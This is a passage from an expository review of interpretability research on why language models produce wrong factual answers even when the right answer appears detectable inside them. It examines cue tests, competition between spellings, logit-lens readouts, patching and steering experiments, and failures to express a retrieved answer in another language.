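Decoys offer a better comparison. When Xia and colleagues supplied a decoy's first letter or character, models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of English definitions and 11% to 29% of Chinese ones. When given the start of the right word instead, they produced that word for 53% to 73% of the same English definitions and 20% to 46% of the Chinese ones. The decoys usually fitted the definitions less well, so a search should also find them less often. But when English decoys fitted about as well as the right word, models still produced the right word more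 often, in 62% of cases compared with 33% for the decoy. In Chinese, the figures were 32% and 31%.

The English gap favours retrieval, but it comes from only 44 definitions, and its 95% interval runs from 8 to 48 points. The right word might also be more common than the decoy, or appear more often near the definition's words in the training data, and either would help a search as well.

If the cue works by narrowing a search, it should help most when few words begin with the letter. Recovery was 65% for the third of words with the least common first letters and 56% for the third with the most common. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the data are compatible with no effect or a large one.

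In another comparison, Sok and colleagues paired factual questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. They started the answer to each question with either its own correct first token or its partner's. Their main results cover cases where the model had given the two tokens about the same probability and neither was among its top candidates. Four models changed their answers at similar rates with either token, but they continued the correct one with more confidence in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

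The models therefore had some information that linked the question to the right answer, though not necessarily the fact itself. A model that had learned only that Paris held a world's fair in 1900 might also continue "P" more confidently than "L" when asked where that year's Olympics were held.

Tests without a hint about the answer's form give stronger evidence of retrieval. Xia and colleagues asked models to think step by step. Five samples with this prompt recovered 31 points more of the English words than five plain retries, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 reasoned answers to each question and counted the question as a success if any answer was right. Their counts for two Llama 3.1 models imply that the errors divide as follows, rounded to whole percentages.

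| Which test produced the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and reasoning | 36% | 29% |
| Cue only | 11% | 18% |
| Reasoning only | 24% | 18% |
| Neither | 30% | 35% |

The model is most likely to have stored a fact when both tests corrected the error, because it then also reached the answer without the cue. Some of these corrections may still be lucky guesses, since one success in 16 was enough to count. When only the cue corrected the error, it may have supplied much of the answer. Facts that neither test recovered may be missing from the model, but both tests can also miss stored facts.

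A successful cue also doesn't show whether the original error was a retrieval failure or a selection failure. In about two-fifths of these models' errors, a possible start of the right answer was already among the leading candidates, so the cue may only have helped the model choose among candidates it already had.

Xia and colleagues note that separating retrieval from constrained search would require finding the target inside the model before giving the cue. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for target names inside three small models, using descriptions of 200 concrete objects. He compared names that a model produced with names that it could match to their descriptions but failed to produce.

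Copying the internal states for a description into another prompt made the right name more likely. The average boost, compared with copying an unrelated description, was about 5 to 12 times smaller for names the model had failed to produce than for names it had produced. The similarity between the states for the description and those for the name did not differ significantly between the two groups. Information about the name was thus still present after a failure, but weaker. However, the copied states covered the whole description, so copying them may have worked much like showing the model the description again.

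Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether a model's states for two wordings of the same description were as consistent when naming failed as when it succeeded. Phi-3-mini met the criterion. SmolLM2-1.7B's states were less consistent when naming failed, but this difference did not hold up in further checks. Qwen2-0.5B had too few cases for a conclusion. He had planned to test initial letters as hints but did not run that experiment, so it remains unknown whether a hint works best for the names that are easiest to detect inside the model before the hint is given.

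## Why does a wrong answer win when the right one is available inside the model?

Under greedy decoding, the right answer can be a strong candidate and still lose. Sometimes an answer with a different meaning is more probable. Sometimes the right answer has the highest total probability, but that probability is split among several spellings, none of which ranks first. The output is wrong in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the model's probabilities.

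### When spellings split the probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can name the same thing, but probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to "PC" is unavailable to "computer". If the test offers only "computer", its score understates how strongly the model favours the concept. However, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this split cannot change the model's choice if all strings outside the options have less total probability than the gap between the two leading options.

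Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, applied the idea to questions with open answers. For each question, they took the accepted spellings supplied with the dataset, usually 5 to 20, and varied their capital letters and leading spaces. They then collected the first token of every version, which gave about 12 to 20 possible openings. The probability of the right answer, summed over its spellings, is

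P(c) = Σ P(v | q), over all tokens v in S(c)

Here q is the question, c is the right answer, and S(c) is the set of tokens that can begin c. The sum covers only the first token of each spelling.

In one of their examples, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three possible first tokens of that answer have a combined probability of 0.501, an average of 0.167 each, but the model writes a wrong answer whose first token has a probability of 0.312. All the other tokens, including that one, share the remaining 0.499. If probabilities were added up by meaning, the right answer would therefore win however the other tokens were grouped, provided that the three tokens really belong to it.

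### How often does the right answer have substantial probability?

Yeom and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 questions from the TriviaQA and NQ-Open benchmarks. Nine were base models, and nine were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions. Yeom and colleagues treated the right answer as available if its summed probability was at least 0.2. The table gives results for seven of the instruction-tuned models, and its last two columns show numbers of questions.

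| Tuned model | Accuracy | Errors with the right answer available | Wrong first token | Right first token, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% | 28% | 157 | 419 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 170 | 610 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 114 | 663 |

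These errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models, at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.4. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but the Llama 70B model made errors of this kind on 26% of all questions, compared with about 13% for the 1B model.

In roughly three-quarters or more of these cases, however, the model produced a correct first token and then continued wrongly. Only about 3% to 10% of all errors were ones where the right answer was available but the model produced a wrong first token. The headline range of 16% to 47% therefore depends mostly on how one interprets the answers that started correctly.

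Some of those answers may have been right. Yeom and colleagues checked whether the output contained an accepted spelling, so if the list had only "Elizabeth II of the United Kingdom", the answer "Elizabeth II" would count as an error with a right first token. When Sok and colleagues had another model grade the answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% on TriviaQA and 53.9% on NQ-Open. Both scores are higher than the 44.7% in the table, which combines the two benchmarks. The difference in grading probably explains some of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the prompts and the selection of questions also differed.

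Their account of how these answers continue does not remove the doubt. They separated answers whose first two tokens matched an accepted spelling from those that departed at the second token. In the tuned models with 70 billion parameters or more, 77% to 83% were in the first group, and the model then chose its next token with near certainty. They interpret this as firm commitment to a wrong phrase, such as "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington". But that answer contains the accepted spelling, so the check they describe should have marked it correct. A correct answer in an unlisted form would also match at first and continue with near certainty.

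### Does writing "Adam" show that the model had "Adam Smith"?

Suppose the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", another of the paper's examples. The token "Adam" can begin the right answer, so its whole probability is counted towards Adam Smith. But a model that was going to write "Adam Lambert" from the start would also give "Adam" a high probability, so the sum doesn't show whether the model gave any probability to Adam Smith.

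Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and their own mathematics shows how serious it can be. They imagine a model that first settles on one of K concepts and then picks a token to express it. The difference between the summed probability and the model's actual belief in the right concept is then at most

(1 − γ) + (K − 1)ε

Here γ is the chance that a model expressing the right concept would begin with one of the listed tokens, and ε is the highest chance that a model expressing some other concept would do so. A model expressing the concept of Adam Lambert will nearly always begin with "Adam", which puts ε close to 1. The bound is then about 1 or more, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

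The probabilities for the second token can show whether the right answer was a close competitor. If "Smith" has a probability of 0.4 after "Adam" and "Lambert" has 0.5, it was. If "Smith" has 0.001, the right first token was probably a coincidence. Yeom and colleagues report only the entropy at this point, which measures how widely the probability is spread. For answers that first went wrong at the second token, it averaged 0.43 in Qwen2.5 72B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 70B. A split of 85% to 15% between two tokens gives an entropy of about 0.42 in natural units, so in these models the right continuation can rarely have been as likely as the wrong one.

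Sok and colleagues tested whether supplying the first token of the right answer would correct a model's errors. When a possible start of the right answer was already among the model's leading candidates, this corrected 54% of the errors for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for the 70B model. In about half the cases where the right beginning looked available, then, the model still could not complete the answer.

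Earlier estimates used even looser criteria. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted an answer as retained if it appeared among the model's most probable tokens. On questions drawn from DBpedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% when only the top token counted and 57.9% when the top five did. But any token sharing three consecutive characters with the answer counted as a match, so "the" would count for "Netherlands".

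A stricter test would look for the full name inside the model before the model writes anything. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is feasible, since some models could reproduce up to 65% of names exactly from a single internal state, without other context. But those states came from text that already contained the name, so researchers would still have to show that the method works on the state just before the model writes "Adam".

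### Which kind of competition is more common?

Errors with a wrong first token avoid most of this ambiguity about how an answer continues, because the model did not begin with any listed spelling. For these errors, Yeom and colleagues calculated the share of the right answer's probability that fell on its most likely opening. They also divided the probability of the wrong token by the summed probability of the right answer's openings. A ratio below 1 means the right answer had more total probability than the wrong token but lost because that probability was split among its spellings. If the ratio is above 1, the wrong token was more probable than all the right openings combined. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, the ratio is 0.312/0.501, or 0.62.

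The next table gives the mean probability of the wrong token and the medians of the other two measures.

| Model | Probability of the wrong token | Share of the right answer's probability on one opening | Wrong token ÷ right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.45 |
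| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Saint Basil's Cathedral is thus an unusual case, at least for large tuned models. In these, one opening typically holds nearly all of the right answer's probability, yet the wrong token is about one and a half times as likely. Even in the large base models, where the right answer's probability is split more among different spellings, the wrong token is usually more likely than all those spellings combined.

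A direct intervention gave a similar result. Yeom and colleagues normalized the form of the 50 most likely tokens, grouped those that matched, and chose the group with the highest total probability instead of the single most likely token. This corrected 5.7% of the wrong first tokens in the base Llama 70B and 6.7% in the base Qwen 72B, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in the tuned versions, which is a handful of questions. Normalizing may fail to join spellings as different as "St" and "Saint", so better grouping might correct somewhat more.

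These figures also undercut one of the paper's main claims, that right and wrong answers with similar support differ in how that support is spread over spellings. In Qwen3.5 9B, the right answer's summed probability was about 0.79 when the model answered correctly and about 0.26 when it began with a wrong token. Both groups passed the 0.2 threshold, but their support was not similar. In the failures, about 98% of the right answer's probability was already on one opening, so concentrating the rest there would not have helped much. The right answer lost because its total probability was too low.

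### What instruction tuning changes

Among these errors, the average probability of the wrong first token rises with model size in tuned models, from about 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models it mostly stays near 0.3. Yeom and colleagues infer that tuning makes large models put more probability on a single answer, whether it is right or wrong.

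It is less clear that tuning makes the right answer available more often. At the 0.2 threshold, the right answer was available in 47.0% of the tuned Llama 70B's errors and 39.5% of the base model's. At 0.1, the order reverses, with 53.6% for the tuned model and 55.7% for the base. At 0.4, the tuned model leads again, with 37.4% against 20.2%. Tuning seems to concentrate probability that was already there. Results from the small Qwen base models can't settle the question, because these models tend to begin with a line break, in which case a measurement at the first token misses the answer.

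Other studies disagree on whether tuning generally makes models overconfident. They measure expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuning six models raised their accuracy by 3.7% on average and their calibration error by 13.1%. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found the tuned version worse calibrated in five pairs of models and better in three. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, tuning cut the error from 0.173 to 0.066. The sharper wrong answers that Yeom and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the model and the task.

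### Reading an answer and writing it

The right answer may also be present in a model's middle layers but have little probability at the end. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied such cases in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, which shares its main title with Sok and colleagues' paper. They ask separately whether an observer can read the first token of the right answer from the model's intermediate states, and whether the final readout would write that token, meaning that it ranks the token above every other token that contains a letter or digit.

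The researchers gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. Each model failed to write the right token for between 358 and 426 of the questions. For each failure, the researchers examined the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model. They called the right answer readable if its highest score in those layers beat that of every decoy. The decoys were other answers to the same kind of question.

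The decoys provide a control that Yu and colleagues' search for stored answers lacked. Ranking above other answers of the same type is better evidence that the model has linked an answer to the question than ranking high in the whole vocabulary.

Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to read the states. The logit lens found the answer in 23% to 42% of failures, a version of the tuned lens in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. When they trained the same probe on randomly chosen answers, it still marked 10% to 15% of failures as readable, so roughly a third to a half of the probe's findings could arise by chance. The methods agreed only partly on which failures were readable, and all three found the answer in just 10% to 16% of cases.

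The readable information affected the output. In 60 failures per model where the right answer was readable, the researchers removed the direction representing that answer from the layer where it was strongest. The right answer's final score relative to the winning token fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction of equal size changed it by less than 0.1. An error in handling repeated questions could have affected which cases were tested, but a later run on five Qwen3 models with the error fixed gave a similar result.

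### The score margin

Whether the model writes the right token depends on its margin over the strongest alternative at the final readout:

m = z(a) − z(b) = (w_a − w_b) · h

Here a is the first token of the right answer, b is the strongest alternative, z is a token's logit, h is the final state after rescaling, and w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows in the readout matrix. If m is negative, b has the higher logit, and greedy decoding writes b instead of a. Under the ratio rule for choosing a lemma, by contrast, a strong competitor only delays the speaker.

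Ruscio and Thompson also split the margin into two parts by subtracting the average final state over many prompts, h̄:

m = (w_a − w_b) · h̄ + (w_a − w_b) · (h − h̄)

The first term is a default preference that does not depend on the question. The second is what this question adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average state gives "Canberra" 3 logits and "Sydney" 6, and that the question about Australia's capital adds 9 to "Canberra" and 8 to "Sydney". The question adds 1 more logit to "Canberra" than to "Sydney", but "Sydney" started 3 ahead, so it ends 2 ahead. "Sydney" is then about seven times as likely as "Canberra", because e² is about 7.4.

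The default favoured the wrong token that won in 67% to 82% of failures, and tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher default scores. But when the researchers removed the direction associated with frequency from the final state, the right token won in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. A wrong answer's frequency may decide close cases, but it did not explain most failures on its own.

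### Is the right answer too weak or the wrong one too strong?

To find out what would reverse a failure, the researchers edited the final state. One edit set the support for the right token to its median level in the same model's successful answers. Another set the support for the alternative to the median level for alternatives in successful answers.

Changing the support for the right token put that token first in 83% to 92% of failures. Changing the support for the alternative put the right token first in only 3% to 8%, and moving the state the same distance in a random direction did so in less than 1%. The main difference between failures and successes was therefore weak support for the right answer, not unusually strong support for the wrong one.

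This does not mean that the models had stored nine-tenths of the facts, because the edit supplies the right answer, and a similar edit might make many wrong answers win too. The random direction does not test this possibility, since it favours no particular answer. A better control would use the same rule to boost a wrong answer of the same type as the right one.

In 7% to 16% of failures in the eight models, the alternative was so strong that the right token would still have trailed it after the edit. In the five Qwen3 models, the share was 51% at 0.6 billion parameters and 14% at 14 billion, though it did not fall steadily in between. An earlier version of the paper described a sharp division between kinds of model, but Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that claim after finding that their code had rescaled the final state twice. In Qwen2.5 3B, the twice-rescaled state reproduced the model's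 own top token only 16% of the time.

### Readable errors were no easier to repair

Right answers that were readable inside the model were harder to make win than unreadable ones, which suggests that a readable answer is not almost ready to be written. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure where the logit lens could read the right answer with one where it could not, matching them by how narrowly the right answer had lost. After the same edit, the right token won less often in the readable cases in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. In the Qwen3 models, the difference was 8 to 31 points and clear in three of five.

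The design of the edit may explain part of this result. Suppose the edit raises the right answer's score to 13. If an unreadable right answer scores 9 and its competitor 11, while a readable one scores 12 and its competitor 14, both right answers trail by 2. The edit corrects the first error but not the second, because it adds 4 to the unreadable answer's score and only 1 to the readable answer's, which started higher.

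The Qwen3 results fit this pattern. At similar margins, readable answers had more support before the edit, and their competitors were more often too strong for the edit to overcome (in the 4B model, in 50% of readable failures and 20% of unreadable ones). Ruscio and Thompson caution that they did not show that stronger competitors were the cause, since they found no clear difference when they directly compared how well the states aligned with the competing tokens. An edit that added the same amount to every right answer would be a fairer test of how close each one was to winning.

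Even so, the result suggests that how easily the right answer can be read from a model's internal states is not a reliable measure of how close the model came to giving it. A lens or probe can find an answer in the middle layers that has a strong competitor at the end, and can miss one that would need only a small boost to become the output.

### Fixing the first token left most answers wrong

After the edit, the models continued writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, 84.6% of the failures now began with the right token, but only 38.0% became correct full answers. Across the eight models, 83% to 93% of the failures began with the right token, and 31% to 38% became correct full answers.

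The edit changed only the first step, so the model had to produce the rest of the answer unaided. Some first tokens, such as "Adam", also began other possible answers, and the model may have continued with one of those. In other cases the first token began only one answer in the comparison set, and the model still failed to complete it. Sok and colleagues usually corrected somewhat more errors by supplying the first token, but they used different questions and models.

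In many of these errors, then, something besides the wrong first token also kept the model from giving the right answer. The model may never have stored the full answer, or the correct first token may not have been enough for it to produce the rest.

### What a successful prompt adds to a failing one

The clearest evidence that a model had a fact available is that it answered the same question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson kept each question's wording but changed the text around it, for example by ending with "The answer is" instead of "Answer:". In each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts in which one got a correct answer and the other a wrong one. A single correct answer could be a lucky guess, but it makes it much less likely that the model lacked the fact.

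Copying the state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt into the failing one made the right token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question did so in 0% to 12%. The successful state thus carried something specific to the fact, not just a general readiness to answer.

Copying only the outputs of the late MLPs from the successful prompt worked in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% when the outputs came from a different question. Late attention had a less consistent effect and was clearly better than the control in only two models. Replacing components in the middle of the network also worked in 39% to 74% of cases, even though the late layers then ran as usual.

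If the model had fully retrieved both answers and the wrong one won only at the end, changes in the middle layers should be less useful. Their success suggests that on some failing prompts the model had retrieved less of the fact by the middle layers, which would make the error at least partly a retrieval failure. But a better state in those layers could also strengthen an answer that was already present, so the transfers do not distinguish between the two explanations.

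### Setting the two studies side by side

Both studies find that the right answer is often detectable when a model makes an error, but they look for it in different places.

| | Yeom and colleagues | Ruscio and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | TriviaQA and NQ-Open | PopQA |
| Models | 18, half tuned and half base, 0.8 to 72 billion parameters | 13, mostly base, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
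| Where the answer must appear | Final probabilities | Middle to late layers |
| Test | All right openings total at least 0.2 | One right opening beats decoys of the same kind |
| Errors that pass | 16% to 47% in tuned models | 23% to 42% with the logit lens |

The percentages are similar by coincidence, since they use different definitions. An answer can be readable in the middle layers and still have almost no probability at the end. It can also pass the 0.2 threshold without beating any decoy, because it shares its first token with the wrong answer.

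The studies also seem to disagree about why the wrong answer wins. In large tuned models, Yeom and colleagues point to a wrong token that has become unusually strong, while the edits by Ruscio and Thompson mostly suggest that the right token is too weak. Much of this difference probably comes from which errors they studied. Yeom and colleagues kept only errors in which the right answer already had substantial probability, so whatever beat it had to be strong. Ruscio and Thompson edited all failures, including those in which the model may not have stored the fact. Strong wrong tokens were more common among their readable failures, which brings the two accounts closer.

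Competition between meanings explains most of the first-token losses for which there is good evidence. The wrong token usually outscored all the right openings combined, and grouping spellings rarely changed the result. Sok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer to each question with 36 different characters. At least one attempt was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in the answer it had originally preferred.

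Competition between spellings also has an effect, but a smaller one. It shows most in small and base models, which spread a right answer's probability over more openings. It also affects Ruscio and Thompson's count of failures, because they counted only the first token of one standard spelling as correct. Judging by their accuracy figures, the model had begun with another accepted spelling in about 3% to 7% of the failures. Some of these may not have been factual errors, since the model could have gone on to give the right answer under another name.

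## Can a model retrieve a fact and fail to put it into the required language?

Multilingual questions are the clearest place to look for expression failures, because researchers can change the language while keeping the fact the same. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa", in English, in the middle layers, but the model wrote the Chinese name for Toronto.

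Some expression failures are not factual errors. If the model had replied "Ottawa" in Latin letters, the answer would have been true but in the wrong language. A misspelled Chinese name would not contradict any fact either, as long as readers could tell which city it meant. "Toronto" is a factual error but harder to classify. The model may have failed to translate "Ottawa" into Chinese, or it may have chosen Toronto over Ottawa at the end, which would be a selection failure.

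Models sometimes reply in the wrong language. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examines questions about documents written in several languages. Models replied to Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions in the wrong language more often when the documents were in a different language from the question. Factual failures and imprecise answers were still the main kinds of error.

### Changing the language without changing the meaning

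An expression failure is possible only if a model represents an answer's meaning at least partly separately from its language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by patching Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

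When the researchers copied the state from any of the first 12 layers, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it from the next few layers changed only the language, and the model wrote "lemon" in Italian. Copying it from later layers also changed the meaning, and the model wrote "book" in Italian. To change only the meaning, the researchers copied the states at the word to be translated instead of those at the end of the prompt, and the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

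The model might still have stored "book" separately for German and French, and translated each version into Chinese in a different way. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over prompts in several pairs of languages. If each state were tied to its language, the average should have been a mixture that the model could not use. Instead, the right Chinese word became more likely, and the same happened in other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages did not help. The model could also write a good definition of the concept from the averaged state.

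These experiments are strong evidence that models can represent simple concepts independently of language. But they used common words for things that are easy to picture, and the prompts supplied the word to translate, so the model did not have to recall a fact.

### The last layers and the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar separation in factual recall. They compiled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, each on the languages it supports. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and 31.3% of BLOOM's. They graded the full answer rather than only its first token.

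In Llama 2, the right answer began to rise in the logit lens's ranking around layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English version fell while the version in the question's language kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the question's language overtook it near the end. In several cases, the right English answer had ranked first before the wrong answer overtook it.

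The curves are averages over many errors, so they do not show how many errors followed this pattern. An average rank can also improve without the right answer ever ranking first.

Wang and colleagues then tried to bypass the last layers. For each language, they used 25 correctly answered questions per relation to fit a linear function, f(h) = Wh + b, that predicts the final state from an earlier one (layer 30 in Llama 2). Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, a net reduction in errors of about 15% in each model.

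The function was trained only on facts the models already answered correctly, so it probably did not supply the new correct answers itself. The gain suggests that some correct answers were present shortly before the output and that the last layers kept the models from giving them. Those layers may have failed to convert the answer into the required language, or they may have strengthened a wrong answer. Bypassing them would help in either case.

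Translating the logit lens's top tokens from the same layers gave the right answer in only 13.9% of cases for Llama 2, so these layers evidently did not hold a ready English answer to most questions. The test may have missed some English answers, though, because the model had already begun to switch languages by layer 30, and single tokens are often fragments that translate badly.

### How many errors follow a correct English answer?

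In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted the cases in which Llama 3.2 3B retrieved a fact but failed to put it into the required language. They used 2,385 prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, on facts such as a country's main religion or the instrument a musician plays. The model gave the right answer as its next token for 21.3% of the prompts.

For each error, Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last position in layer 21 of 28. The right English answer ranked first in 21.7% of errors. They attribute these errors to a failure to translate the answer, and the other 78.3% to a failure to recall it in English.

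The first figure depends on the layer. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the right English answer ranked first.

| Layer | In wrong answers | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0% | 54.9% |
| 21 | 21.7% | 75.8% |
| 22 | 24.5% | 80.1% |
| 25 | 24.6% | 70.5% |
| 26 | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| 27 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

The share of errors stays between 22% and 25% from layer 21 to layer 25, then doubles. The matching method may explain part of this increase. A token counted as the English answer if it matched any part of that answer, so "ma" would count for "mammal" even though it also begins the Spanish *mamífero*. Such fragments should be most common in the last layers, where the model prepares its output.

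The lens also found no English answer at layer 21 in 123 of the 508 correct cases. Either the model can answer without going through English, or the lens sometimes misses the English step. The 78.3% may therefore include errors in which the model had reached the right answer in a form the lens did not detect.

Separate evidence suggests that many errors begin earlier. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts but 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Disabling the five attention heads that mattered most for English recall also harmed correct answers in other languages, but had little effect on wrong ones. This suggests that the model made little use of those heads when it answered wrongly, which would be a retrieval failure.

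Lu and colleagues also gave the model the English answers and asked it to translate them. It succeeded in 56.1% of cases, compared with 21.3% when it had to recall the fact. They conclude that the model can translate better than it does during recall. But the 21.3% is calculated over all the facts, including those the model never recalled. When the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, the model's final answer was right in 385 of 792 cases, or 48.6%, which is much closer to 56.1%. Some of the translation failures may occur because this small model cannot translate certain words.

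### Steering the model towards translation

To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal state in two ways. The first change adds a translation vector, which is the difference between two average states at the last position:

Δ = (average state when translating) − (average state when recalling facts)

The first change adds Δ at layer 21. The second adds a recall vector, the average state from prompts that include five worked examples, at layer 3 and at double strength. Both vectors are averages over all the languages and relations, so neither can provide information about which answer belongs to which question.

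The table shows the percentage of right answers on the test questions.

| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All five | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |

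(The paper's headline figure for the average gain from both vectors is 19 points, slightly less than the table implies.)

The recall vector accounts for most of the gain. Adding the translation vector to it raised overall accuracy by less than two points. This fits the finding that, for most errors, there was no correct English answer at layer 21.

The translation vector did improve translation, the step it targeted. When the right English answer was present, the share of right final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages. Much of this gain came from Chinese, which went from 0% to 67%. Without Chinese, the average rose from 49% to 68%.

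The vector carries no information about particular facts, so these gains are better evidence that the model had stored the answers than gains from an edit that supplies the right answer would be. They are weaker evidence that the model had been making false statements, because the test required the answer to be the very next token and counted a right answer after a quotation mark or an extra word as wrong. The translation prompts ended with "Translation:", which calls for an immediate answer, so part of the vector's effect may have been to make the model answer at once. A formatting problem is plausible because the model's accuracy was 2.4% in Chinese but 36% in Spanish.

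Later work has nevertheless adopted the idea of a late step that translates a retrieved answer. For example, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) use it in *PolyFact* to motivate training for consistency across languages.

### Does an English word in the middle layers show that the model has the meaning?

The logit lens can describe a state only by listing tokens. In a model trained mostly on English, the nearest token to a language-neutral concept will often be an English word. When the lens shows an English word in the middle layers, the state could therefore represent a concept, an English string, or a general tendency to write English.

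Results from more multilingual models suggest that the model retrieves a concept rather than an English string. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, had two models translate single words. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct words that the lens found in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but 30.7% in Aya 23 8B, which was tuned for 23 languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that the lens showed the word for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once when the model was given a music clip and an English prompt. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards in a model trained on Japanese.

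A model can also have a tendency to write English that is separate from any content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) chose sentences that a model translated well in one language pair and badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, when the successful run was translating into English, copying the state at layer 16 made most outputs English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well.

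Content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. When both runs translated into the same language, the state from the right sentence improved the translation at that layer, while a state from another sentence made it worse. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never did much better than chance. Two other models showed the same order, although the steps were less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B.

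The English default can explain why a middle-layer word is English, but not why it is "Ottawa" instead of "Toronto". A default answer could sometimes explain the choice of word, because many of Lu and colleagues' questions ask for something with few possible answers, such as a religion, a colour or a class of animal. A model that ranked "mammal" first for every animal would often seem to have retrieved the right class. Unlike Ruscio and Thompson, Lu and colleagues did not compare the right answer with decoys.

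Bafna and colleagues' estimate of translation failures needs similar care. They calculated what share of a model's failures came after the right meaning had appeared in an earlier layer:

(words right in some earlier layer − words right in the output) / words wrong in the output

The share exceeded half in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama, and reached 91% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama. These shares are much higher than Lu and colleagues' 21.7%, but a word counted as right if it appeared in any of several layers and in nearly any of 36 languages, which gave many chances for a match. The prompt also supplied the word to be translated, so the model had much less to retrieve. A model that gives the wrong Marathi word for "cat" has failed to express a meaning, but it has not made a factual error about cats.

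The evidence supports a middle-layer representation of meaning that is not simply English text. When a model gives a wrong answer but the logit lens shows the right one in English, the model may have retrieved the fact and failed to express it in the required language. To establish this, researchers would also have to show that the model's internal state during the error carried the right meaning. They could, for instance, copy that state into a prompt that asks for a definition, as Dumas and colleagues did with states from successful cases.

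### Other reasons why answers differ between languages

When a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Persian, the error may have arisen before the model tried to put the answer into Persian. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) describes two transitions, one that maps the question into a shared space of concepts and one that maps the answer out of it. If the model does not connect the Persian name of a city with what it has stored about that city, the error is a retrieval failure.

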